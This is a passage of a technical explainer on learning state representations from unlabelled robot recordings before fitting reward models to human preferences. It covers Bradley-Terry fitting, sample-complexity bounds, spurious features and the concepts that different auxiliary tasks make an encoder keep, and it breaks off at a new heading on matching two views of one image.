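# Learning state representations without labels before learning preferences

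## What does a machine learn when it learns what people prefer?

Preference learning trains machines on people's choices between alternatives. A person watches two short recordings of a robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores new behaviour by how much people would like it. A second algorithm then trains the machine to earn high scores. OpenAI used this method to fine-tune ChatGPT. The method suits goals that people can recognise but would struggle to write down. Kaufmann, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of an autonomous car, where travel time, fuel and safety compete with passenger comfort, and the right balance may depend on the time of day or someone's mood.

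A reward model must represent what is happening (the cup is tilting, the cup is near the laptop) and assign a value to each of those facts. Most systems learn to do both at once from people's choices. A less common approach is to learn the representation first, from recordings that nobody has judged, and then use people's choices only to learn the values.

### The cup, the laptop and the film

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup past an open laptop while a film plays on a television behind the arm. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) uses much the same scene, without the film, in which the user wants the cup to stay away from the laptop in case it spills.

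A *state*, written s, is a description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the arm's position (which also gives the distance from the cup to the laptop), the tilt of the cup, whether the cup is full, the colour of the wall, and the film. The colour of the wall and whether the cup is full don't change during a trip. The film changes constantly and fills much of the camera image, while the coffee covers only a few pixels. People who watch the arm care about the tilt, the distance to the laptop and whether the cup is full, but not about the wall or the film. A *concept* is an aspect of the state that people may care about, regardless of how they value it.

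The robot receives an *observation*, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles, rather than the state itself. One observation often leaves something out. A single image shows where the arm is, but it takes at least two to show how fast the arm is moving. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the common remedy of feeding in the last few observations together.

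An *action* is a command to the motors. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state a probability for every possible action. When the arm follows a policy, it produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. A short piece of a trajectory is a *segment*. A *reward* r(s) is a number for how good a state is, and the *return* R of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, though many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error until its returns are high. It normally starts from a reward that somebody has programmed, but in preference learning the machine has to learn the reward.

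### From choices to scores

A *preference label* is a person's judgment of which of two segments is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that later work follows. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them, which removed the pair from the data. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the policy kept training against the current reward model, and its new attempts supplied the next clips.

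To get from such answers to a reward, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns two returns into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in return. If segment A has a return of 2 and segment B a return of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. Equal returns give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

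Fitting uses the formula to infer rewards from people's choices. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the total penalty over all labels.

The prediction depends only on the difference in return, so adding a constant to every state's reward doesn't change it when the segments are equally long. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. The formula also makes a mistaken answer less likely as the gap in return widens, but human raters sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs. The same team therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. Under that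 assumption the 73% falls to 71%, and no prediction can exceed 95%. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, divide the returns by a *temperature*, a number that sets how sharply choices follow rewards. At a temperature of 2, the original 73% falls to 62%.

### The encoder holds the concepts and the head holds the values

The simplest reward model that separates the two kinds of knowledge is a weighted sum:

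r(s) = w · phi(s)

Here phi(s) is a short list of numbers that describes the state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used this form for driving. Its phi recorded facts such as whether the car had just hit another one and whether it was in the middle lane, and its w gave the relative importance of each. In current systems, phi is usually a neural network called the *encoder*, and its output is the *representation*. The part that turns the representation into a score is the *head*.

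Two of the entries for the cup are its clearance from the laptop and its tilt, and each is added up over a segment. Segment A has a total clearance of 3 and a total tilt of 1. Segment B keeps the cup further from the laptop but tilts it more, with totals of 4 and 3. For a person whose weights are 1 for clearance and −1 for tilt, the returns are 2 for A and 1 for B, and the model gives a 73% probability of choosing A, as before. For someone who minds tilt only a quarter as much, the returns are 2.75 and 3.25, and the probability of choosing A drops to 38%. The two people disagree about which segment is better, but the encoder is the same for both. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on the idea that the reward changes with the task, user and circumstances, while the features beneath it stay largely the same.

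Fullness is harder to handle because it changes how people judge the other features. In one example in *SIRL*, the user wants a mug of coffee kept well away from the laptop, but a mug holding only an espresso shot may stand close by, to leave the rest of the table free. If the cup is full in both segments, a separate term for fullness adds the same amount to each return and cancels out, so a weighted sum of clearance, tilt and fullness cannot express "tilt is bad when the cup is full". Either the representation must include an entry for the combination, say tilt multiplied by fullness, or the head must be more flexible than a list of weights, such as a small neural network.

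A flexible head makes the line between concepts and values less clear, since it can build new concepts out of the ones it receives, but it cannot recover what the encoder has discarded. If phi gives the same numbers for a full cup and an empty one, every reward computed from phi scores the two alike, however many preference labels are collected. As Bobu and colleagues noted in 2022, the choice of features limits which rewards can be learned, however powerful the function that combines them. A representation is *sufficient* if it keeps every distinction on which the reward depends. A representation that falls slightly short may still do little harm. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward differs from the best weighted sum by some error in each state, their method loses performance at most in proportion to the largest such error. But an encoder that ignores the coffee may cause a large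 error in the states where a spill is likely.

### Training an encoder without labels, and testing it

*Self-supervised learning* trains a network on targets that come from the data itself. An algorithm might hide part of a recording and train the network to fill it in, or present two images and train the network to tell whether they belong together. No one has to label the data, so there can be a lot of it. A robot arm that has run for a week has produced many states and actions, even if no one has compared any pairs of segments.

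An *auxiliary task* is a prediction problem used to shape the encoder. The standard case is predicting the next state. The encoder turns the current state into phi(s), a second network predicts the next state from phi(s) and the motor command, and the recording contains the right answer. The prediction error is used to adjust both networks, and the second network is discarded after training. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, state that the answers to such tasks don't matter in themselves and that the purpose is to learn the representation. Auxiliary tasks can run alongside reinforcement learning, the arrangement on which Echchahed and Castro concentrate, or they can come first, as in *label-free pretraining*, where the encoder learns from them before anyone uses a preference label.

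In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) pooled trajectories of simulated walking robots from many users, set the labels aside, and trained an encoder to predict the change from one state to the next, given the current state and action. They then fixed the encoder and used the labels ("good" or "bad" for each segment) to fit several heads, one for each group of users with similar preferences. An encoder is *frozen* if its weights stay fixed while the reward is learned, and *fine-tuned* if training on the preference labels also changes them. Yang and colleagues first find the direction in a frozen representation that best fits the labels, then fine-tune the representation on those labels.

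The usual way to test whether an encoder has picked up the tilt of the cup is with a *linear probe*, a linear regression that predicts a concept from the frozen representation. The concept's true value must be known, for instance from a simulator. For concepts that come in categories, the probe is a linear classifier. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) probes for the positions of a robot's wrist and the object it handles, and scores the predictions by R-squared, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The probe has to be simple because a large network could work out the concept itself, and its success would then reveal little about the encoder (*Contrast encodes inductive bias*, 2026). Bobu, Peng and colleagues use the same idea to define a representation that matches a person's. A linear map should recover the person's representation from the machine's,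 and the machine's should have few dimensions.

Probe scores need a baseline. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) probed encoders for facts such as the positions of objects in 22 video games. In the game Bowling, their self-supervised encoder scored 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. An untrained network with random weights scored 0.48, and always guessing the most common value scored 0.33. The split between training and test data matters too. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* keeps all frames from an episode on the same side of the split. This is essential when probing for the fullness of the cup, because fullness and wall colour both stay constant during a trip. A probe trained on other frames from the same trip could recognise the trip by its wall colour and give the right answer even if the representation contained no information about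 the coffee.

### From written features to learned ones

In the oldest of these methods, a designer wrote phi by hand and the algorithm learned only w. Abbeel and Ng learned w from an expert's demonstrations, and remarked that although they could drive, they could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used comparisons instead of demonstrations, also for driving and with hand-written features. Hand-written lists of features always leave something out. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) presents a deep network that learns the features and their combination together from demonstrations, though it needed more demonstrations to match the accuracy of well-chosen features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a network to do the same from preferences, on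 Atari games and simulated robots, with no hand-written features and with feedback on less than 1% of the system's experience. This is called *end-to-end* training because the labels shape the whole network, from observation to reward.

The move back towards two stages came from robotics, where labels are expensive. In *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2022), Bobu and Peng argued for teaching a robot the representation first and the task second, with people teaching both. Two years later, Kaufmann and colleagues argued for using self-supervised learning for the first stage. Kim and colleagues have since built such a system, as have Yang and colleagues, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that end-to-end training is still the dominant practice.

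## Why learn concepts before preferences?

The case for training the encoder first has four premises. Preference labels are scarce, while unlabelled recordings are plentiful. Fitting a few weights on known features takes fewer labels than fitting a whole network. One encoder can serve many people and tasks. Finally, a reward model trained on labels alone often learns the wrong features. Evidence supports each premise, but even together they do not guarantee that the encoder keeps the right concepts or that the labels are sufficient to distinguish between them.

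### Labels are scarce and recordings are plentiful

A preference comparison yields at most one bit of information (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*). Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer. At that pace, one person would need 42 to 69 hours to give 50,000 answers, which would fit into about six kilobytes. By contrast, a robot arm that logs its state ten times a second records about six million steps in a week. Kaufmann and colleagues note that such recordings often already exist.

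Much of that data is irrelevant, though, like the film in the arm's camera images. Someone also has to find a prediction problem that makes the encoder record the cup's tilt. Bobu and Peng argue that this takes considerable effort and expertise, and that designers still end up working by hand, on training objectives instead of features.

### Fewer weights need fewer labels

Suppose the encoder is finished, its output has d entries, and the reward is the weighted sum w · phi(s). Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how accurately n labels determine w when people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weights that best fit the labels satisfy

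error ≤ C · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where C depends on neither d nor n. To get the error, take each labelled pair, subtract the true difference in return from the fitted one, and compute the root mean square over all pairs. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels. Holding it fixed takes a number of labels roughly proportional to d.

The simulated robot arm in *SIRL* shows how much d can vary. Bobu and colleagues describe each trajectory by 2,037 numbers, 97 for each of 21 moments, but their simulated person cares about only four features: whether the object is upright and its distances to the table, the laptop and a person. With δ at 5%, d + ln(1/δ) is 7 for the four features and 2,040 for the raw numbers, so the same guarantee takes about 290 times as many labels. Even with that many labels, the raw numbers would do worse, because no weighted sum of coordinates gives a distance.

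The theorem makes strong assumptions. The features must be known, fixed and bounded, the weights must be bounded, and the true reward must be exactly a weighted sum of the features. C also grows exponentially with the largest reward magnitude these bounds allow, because when one segment is far better, people choose it almost every time, and their answers barely show whether the gap in return is 5 or 10.

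The theorem also does not prove that end-to-end training needs more labels. For nonlinear rewards, such as those a neural network computes, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound with an extra term that remains however many labels people give, and they leave open whether a better proof could remove it. So a network has no guarantee comparable to the one for learning a few weights on good features. Only experiments can show how many labels learning features first saves in practice.

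Weights that fit the labelled pairs well can still produce bad behaviour. The same paper constructs a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, regardless of the number of labels. An action that rarely appears in the comparisons can get a high score by chance, which leads the policy to pick it. If a margin for uncertainty is subtracted from each score, the loss shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. This margin has a simple formula when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. For a neural network, Zhu and colleagues suggest approximations instead.

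### One encoder can serve many people and tasks

The physics of a moving cup is the same for every user. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore expect a representation learned for one task to remain valid for any other task with the same dynamics, so that only the reward has to be relearned. Preferences can change even for a single user. In one example from Bobu and colleagues, a user wants a favourite mug carried close to the table so that it survives a fall. On another day, steam from a meal interferes with the robot's vision, and the same user wants the robot to keep well away from the table to avoid collisions. Both preferences depend on the distance to the table, but with opposite signs.

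*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) tested a related idea on text. The data contained ordinary requests for help and prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, with labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. In training, each objective was paired mostly with one type of prompt. One reward model received the objective as an extra input, while another had a shared representation and a separate head for each objective. The model with separate heads was significantly more accurate on combinations that were rare in training, such as harmful prompts judged for helpfulness. When each objective appeared with only one type of prompt, however, every model scored just under 55% on the missing combinations. The results favour separating the representation from the values, but the representation was learned from preference labels, so they don't test label-free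 pretraining.

Training one network on several tasks does not by itself produce concepts that transfer. Hwang and colleagues trained a reward model on three simulated tasks, with 2,000 labels for each: pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. On a fourth task, picking and placing without a wall, the model chose the better segment only 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

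Sharing an encoder also has drawbacks. An encoder for many people must keep everything that any of them cares about, which increases d and therefore the number of labels each person must give. Bobu and Peng add that a general representation will always contain features irrelevant to the task. Features are often correlated in practice, so the reward model may put weight on the wrong ones. The irrelevant features would do no harm if all the features were independent.

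### Labels alone can teach the wrong features

A *spurious feature* correlates with the labels in the training data but is not what people care about. If the film happened to show night scenes whenever the arm spilled coffee, a reward model could fit every label by penalising dark pixels. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion*.

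Tien, He and colleagues studied the problem in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In their three main tasks, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. The team first trained a competent policy on the true reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to produce 324 trajectories of varying quality. Comparing every pair gave 52,326 labels, all correct under the true reward. They fitted a small neural network to these labels and trained a new policy on the learned reward.

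| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success of a policy trained on the learned reward | Success of a policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a smaller distance. Both fall until the spoon reaches the mouth. Beyond that point the distance grows but the signed difference keeps falling, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average return of 277, against 124 for the policy trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the learned reward rather than the reinforcement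 learning.

More labels raised success in the feeding task from 5.7% with 780 labels to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set, but made little difference in the other two tasks. When the simulated people sometimes gave wrong answers, test accuracy stayed high but the policies got worse.

Two results from Tien and colleagues support learning concepts first. In the scratching task, the network's inputs contained enough information to determine whether the robot had scratched properly, yet learning failed even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply once the team added a single input that recorded whether a proper scratch had occurred. In another task, with a simulated running robot, the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was already an input. The learned reward in that task roughly matched the true one with 7,140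 or more labels.

But in both cases people had supplied the concept, and an encoder trained on unlabelled data might learn the wrong ones. In the reaching task, the arm learned to fold up and spin because high joint speeds were slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the inputs greatly improved the results. Yet an encoder that predicts the next state needs those inputs, since they determine where the arm goes next. Bobu and colleagues raise a similar objection to self-supervised learning from images, which may retain many visual details that people don't care about.

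Hwang and colleagues later isolated the problem more cleanly by simulating a robot that must handle the larger of two cubes. In the training pairs for the picking task, the larger cube was always red and the smaller one always blue. A reward model that worked from camera images chose the right trajectory 83.3% of the time on new pairs with the same colours. When the researchers swapped the colours, its accuracy fell to 16.7%, well below chance, so it had learned to go by colour. In a version that used the cubes' measurements instead of images, raising the number of labels from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped methods that learned from choices alone.

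Reward models for chatbots can learn to rely on the length or style of a response in the same way. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tries to prevent this by splitting the representation into factors that determine the reward and factors that should not affect it.

Unlabelled data can sometimes help directly. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model must pick the odd one out of five foods. In one training set, four of the foods were always fruits, so "choose whatever isn't a fruit" fitted every label. A model trained only on these labelled examples did about as well as random guessing (20%) on other kinds of food. A model that also received unlabelled examples of those foods learned the correct rule. The test was small and artificial, and the unlabelled examples came from the same food categories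 as the final test.

### When the encoder merges two states

In two segments, the arm carries the cup close past the laptop at the same tilt. The cup is full of coffee in the first and empty in the second, and the laptop's owner nearly always prefers the second. If the encoder leaves out the coffee, both segments get the same return, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts 50%. The penalty is then −ln(0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever segment the owner chooses, and more labels can't lower it while the encoder is frozen. A model that included the coffee and predicted the owner's choice with 95% confidence could lower the average penalty to about 0.2.

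In symbols, sufficiency means that phi(s) = phi(s′) implies r(s) = r(s′), and this must hold for every person whose reward the system has to learn. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make much the same assumption for text and call it *latent sufficiency*. An encoder that discards nothing is sufficient, but d is then enormous and the encoder no longer reduces the number of labels needed. The encoder therefore has to learn a representation that is both sufficient and small before any preference labels are available.

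When the labelled pairs also differ in other ways, a missing concept can distort the weights a reward model gives to other features. In a version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues learned a reward that gave a success rate of 97.3%. When they removed the information about where the food was from the inputs, success fell to 4.0%, and the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The new reward model put more weight on a joint angle and some of the motor commands, none of which affected the true reward. The robot could still do the task without the missing information, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. The failure came from the reward model, which could not learn the true reward without it.

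A missing concept is also hard to notice. Bobu and Peng warn that when a representation cannot explain someone's choices, the choices may look like random mistakes. Collecting more labels, the usual remedy for random mistakes, doesn't help if the encoder has merged the two options being compared. A better check is to ask the person to compare the same pair several times. If their answers agree while the model still gives each option a 50% chance, the encoder has lost a distinction the person uses.

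### When two concepts always vary together

Even if an encoder keeps both clearance and tilt, the preference labels may not determine the reward. Suppose that in every labelled pair, one segment has 1 unit more clearance from the laptop and 1 unit less tilt than the other. The table shows how often three people who weight clearance and tilt differently would choose that segment, and how they would choose in a new pair where one segment has 1 unit more of both.

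| What the person minds | Weight on clearance | Weight on tilt | Chooses more clearance, less tilt | Chooses more clearance, more tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | −1 | 88% | 50% |
| Only closeness to the laptop | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Only tilt | 0 | −2 | 88% | 12% |

No number of labels of the first kind can distinguish these people. The bound from Zhu and colleagues doesn't help either, because it measures error only on the labelled pairs, where all three sets of weights make the same predictions. The wrong weights do no harm as long as clearance and tilt keep varying together. *CIVIL* (2025) makes the same point about robots that learn from demonstrations. If the cup always stands next to a bowl during training, a robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and nobody will notice the mistake until someone moves the bowl.

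Imperfect correlations cause errors too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated preference labels for chatbot responses from a weighted sum of two scores, one for truthfulness and one for following instructions. They then varied the correlation between the scores in the training data. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, the reward model was right on 67.8% of new pairs with the same correlation, but on only 59.7% of pairs where the two scores tended to move in opposite directions.

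Having separate entries for clearance and tilt makes the gap in the labels easy to find, though it doesn't show which one matters. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference is least covered by earlier pairs. Their formula divides the difference in each direction by the variation already seen there plus a small constant. With a constant of 0.01, another pair like the old ones scores about 1 and the new pair in the table scores about 14. One answer to the new pair is weak evidence because people sometimes choose inconsistently, but repeated answers would distinguish the three people. This works only if the encoder has learned clearance and tilt as separate concepts. If the two also move together throughout the unlabelled recordings, the encoder may store a single number for both, and then no question will separate them.

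Collecting fresh labels may not be enough. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten new trajectories from the latest policy, labelled every pair that included any of them, and updated the reward and the policy. The learned reward still predicted the labels well, but the policy still performed poorly. They had not selected pairs to separate one feature from another.

People can also resolve the ambiguity by giving a reason for their choice. Hwang and colleagues attached the sentence "the cube is larger" to each choice and used a language model to turn it into a direction in the representation. They then trained the reward model so that differences along that direction explained the choice and everything else counted equally for both trajectories. In the version that used measurements, accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours was 82.0%, compared with 54.0% for a model trained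 on that task's choices alone. With reasons for only a quarter of the choices, accuracy was 78.3%. However, all the choices and reasons were simulated, and Hwang and colleagues caution that real people's explanations may be noisy or expensive to collect.

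## Which auxiliary tasks are used, and what does each make the encoder keep?

Auxiliary tasks differ in which parts of a recording they use. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022) calls the part that the encoder receives the *context* and the part that the second network predicts the *target*. The encoder is trained on the relationship between the two, so the choice of pair largely determines what it learns. An encoder has to record the whole scene to help redraw a camera image, but it only has to record what shows how the arm moved to help identify the last motor command.

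*Contextures* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formalises this idea by ranking functions of the context by how strongly they correlate with functions of the target. It proves that, for a large class of training methods, the ideal encoder with d outputs captures the top d functions. Suppose the context is one image of the arm and the target is the next image. The wall colour ranks at the top because its value in one image perfectly predicts its value in the other, while a random flicker on the television ranks at the bottom. A target unrelated to the context makes a poor task because there is nothing to learn. An exact copy of the context is also a poor target, because every aspect of the image correlates perfectly with itself and the ranking gives no reason to keep one over another.

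In the formulas below, o_t is the observation at step t, a_t is the motor command that follows it, and ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of x.

### Reconstruction

In reconstruction, the target is the context itself. The encoder compresses the image o_t into phi(o_t), and a second network, the *decoder*, turns phi(o_t) back into an image ô_t. Together, the two networks form an *autoencoder*. Since the target includes everything in the input, what the encoder keeps depends on the small size of phi and on how the loss counts errors.

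A *variational autoencoder* adds a charge for storing information. For each entry of phi, its encoder outputs a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. As Botteghi, Poel and Brune (2022), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain, the loss has two parts. With squared pixel errors it is

loss = ‖o_t − ô_t‖² + β · KL

KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the bell curves for this image lie from a standard one with mean 0 and spread 1. It is zero if the encoder outputs the standard curve for every image, but then phi contains no information. Storing a fact therefore lowers the total loss only if it reduces the pixel error by more than it adds to the second term. Raising β increases the penalty for storing information.

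This rule favors the film over the coffee. Suppose the image has 64 × 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The film fills 1,600 pixels and the coffee 12. If the encoding doesn't include whether the cup is full, the decoder's best prediction for those 12 pixels is halfway between coffee and empty cup. If the two differ by 0.3, each pixel is off by 0.15, and the squared error is 12 × 0.0225 = 0.27. If the film's pixels vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, leaving out the film adds an error of 1,600 × 0.04 = 64. An entry that explained 1% of the film's variation would reduce the error by 0.64, more than twice as much as an entry for fullness.

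The film therefore takes up most of the capacity, and the encoder is likely to lose fullness. It keeps the wall colour, which affects many pixels and takes only a few numbers to store. It also keeps the arm's position, because the arm is large. Tilting the cup changes fewer pixels, so the encoder may keep the tilt only roughly. Botteghi and colleagues consider this the major flaw of reconstruction, since the loss does not separate relevant features from background texture.

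*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) tests for this problem with the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark in which natural videos play behind a simulated robot. It evaluates each method on videos that did not appear in training.

One remedy is to reconstruct only part of the input. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) describes encoders that receive touch signals and readings of the robot's joints. Training tends to favour the steadier joint readings and neglect touch, so one of the proposed tasks is to reconstruct the touch signal alone. Similarly, the encoder for an arm with a force sensor in its wrist could be trained to reconstruct the force reading. A full cup weighs more than an empty one, so fullness would matter a great deal for that reconstruction.

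Reconstruction works better when the important things are large. In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (2026), Kosova and Croce trained two identical video encoders, one to reconstruct pixels and the other to predict features of the video. The reconstructing encoder preserved substantially more information about the physical state. Chen and colleagues studied a variational autoencoder for CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs towards a coin. They found that its representations clustered by the player's expected return, but not by the action an expert would take, and suggest that returns depend on coarse features, such as closeness to the coin, while actions depend on fine details. That would favour reward learning, but the evidence is mixed, because pretraining a network that resembles a reward function changed its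 performance little.

### Forward dynamics

Forward dynamics is next-state prediction, with the current observation as the context and the next one as the target. The motor command goes to the second network and not to the encoder, because the encoder must later describe states in which nobody has chosen a command yet. If the target is the next image, the pixel-count problem returns. Many recent systems predict the next representation instead:

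loss = ‖T(phi(o_t), a_t) − phi(o_{t+1})‖²

T is the network that makes the prediction. The encoder produces both sides of this comparison, so it could reach zero loss by giving the same output for every image, which is called collapse. Below, we assume the system has some safeguard against this.

The encoder keeps the arm's position and the cup's tilt because the commands change them in a regular way. It also tends to keep the wall colour, which is perfectly predictable and easy to see. Fullness is just as predictable, and the ranking of Zhai and colleagues puts it near the top. But their theory describes the ideal encoder, which training may not find, and fullness shows in only a dozen pixels, which are easy to miss. Recordings of spills would help, because a tilted cup spills only if it has coffee in it, so predicting the stain requires information about the coffee.

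The encoder keeps the film to the extent that it is predictable. Within a shot, each frame resembles the last, so the encoder can store the scene and its brightness without adding much to the loss. It can leave out details that change at random, since storing them would only raise the loss. Predicting several steps ahead can capture longer-term dependencies, as Echchahed and Castro note. It should also make the encoder favour the arm over the film, because the arm's position is still predictable from the commands after 20 steps, while the film may have cut to another scene by then.

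Kosova and Croce found that their reconstructing encoder was slightly better for predicting a single step, but their predictive encoder accumulated less error when the system fed its own predictions back in to look further ahead. The predictive encoder was also more robust to low-level changes in the image.

### Inverse dynamics

Inverse dynamics reverses the question. The context is a pair of consecutive observations, and the target is the command that came between them:

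loss = ‖I(phi(o_t), phi(o_{t+1})) − a_t‖²

The network I predicts the command. If the commands are distinct choices, such as buttons on a game controller, the loss is the negative logarithm of the network's predicted probability for the correct command.

The target is the recorded command, so the encoder cannot make the task easier by collapsing. As *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) explains, if every image had the same representation, the best prediction would be the average command, and the loss would equal the variance of the commands. Any lower loss means the representations contain information about the movement.

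The encoder processes each image separately, so it cannot store the movement. It has to record the arm's position and the cup's tilt in both images so that I can compare them. Fullness, wall colour and film give no information about the command, so the encoder can drop all three. Fullness would matter only if the coffee's weight noticeably changed how far a command moves the arm.

Ivashkov and colleagues tested this with a coloured dot on a white canvas, using inverse and forward dynamics together. Each action shifted the dot horizontally and vertically. The encoder had 64 outputs, but almost all the variation in them lay along two directions, which matched the dot's two coordinates. When the team added a second dot that moved at random, the representation still had two main directions and did not capture the new dot. In another test, the actions moved a triangle but did not control its rotation.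 Images decoded from the representation showed the triangle as a blob in the right place, blurred over all angles.

Forward dynamics contributed to this result. Storing the random dot neither lowers nor raises the inverse loss, but it raises the forward loss because the dot's next position is unpredictable. A film is more predictable than a random dot, so the forward loss penalizes storing it less.

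Inverse dynamics can also discard too much. In a simulated block-pushing task, a linear probe for the block's orientation scored 0.66, compared with 0.93 for a similar system that replaced the inverse loss with a rule keeping the representations spread out. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may lose information that later tasks need if it is irrelevant to the training actions, and they regard this as an advantage. For preference learning it is a serious drawback, since people care whether the cup is full. Their method may also keep an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany certain actions. If the person steering the arm always slowed down during the film's quiet scenes, the film would help predict the commands.

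Commands also contain little information. *UI-Oceanus* (2026) compares prediction tasks for agents that operate software through its screen, using the same five million recorded transitions for each. Predicting a text description of the next screen (forward dynamics) scored best, at 54.4%, and predicting the previous screen scored 52.2%. Predicting the action (inverse dynamics) did poorly. The paper attributes this to the target containing only the action's type and coordinates, and to the task being so easy that the loss soon stopped falling.

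### Temporal distance

The context can also be two observations from the same trip, with the number of steps between them, k, as the target:

loss = (D(phi(o_t), phi(o_{t+k})) − k)²

The network D estimates the number of steps between two states. Echchahed and Castro describe a stricter definition, the smallest number of steps the system could take to get from one state to the other. If the arm pauses for five seconds, the recorded number of steps grows but the smallest possible number does not.

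To estimate either number, the encoder must represent how far along its route the arm is. Tilt helps if it changes regularly, such as when the arm always tips the cup at the end to pour. The encoder can drop the wall colour and the fullness of the cup, because they are the same in both images regardless of k. If the arm makes many trips during the same film, the encoder might estimate the elapsed time from the film's scenes, without using the arm's position.

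A small change to which frames are compared can make the wall colour worth encoding again. *DynaFLIP* (2026), a method for training robot vision, uses a loss that places nearby frames of a video closer together than distant ones. The loss also uses a frame from another video. If that video shows a different room, the wall colour helps distinguish the two videos, so encoding it can help reduce the loss.

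### Masked prediction

In masked prediction, the context is a trajectory with some items hidden, and the targets are the hidden items. Language models such as BERT learn this way, by filling in missing words. *RePreM* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to recordings of video games and simulated robots. It picks random states and actions as starting points and masks a short run of items of the same kind from each. It replaces 80% of the masked items with a fixed placeholder and 10% with a random item from the data, and leaves 10% unchanged. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reads the whole segment and predicts a representation for each masked item. The loss is low when the prediction is closer to the true item than to the others in the segment.

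Predicting a hidden action between two visible states is an inverse-dynamics problem. Predicting a hidden state from the states and actions before it is close to a forward-dynamics problem, although the network may also see what happens later. The encoder therefore keeps the arm's position and the cup's tilt. It probably keeps the film too, because the film changes from frame to frame and the neighbouring frames show what the missing one looks like. The cup's fullness and the wall colour are the same throughout the segment, so they don't help the network tell the true state from the other candidates.

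The choice of what to hide also matters. A *masked autoencoder* hides patches of a single image and fills in the pixels. Its loss is computed over pixels, as in reconstruction, so the film and the wall affect it far more than the coffee does.

### Matching two views of one image

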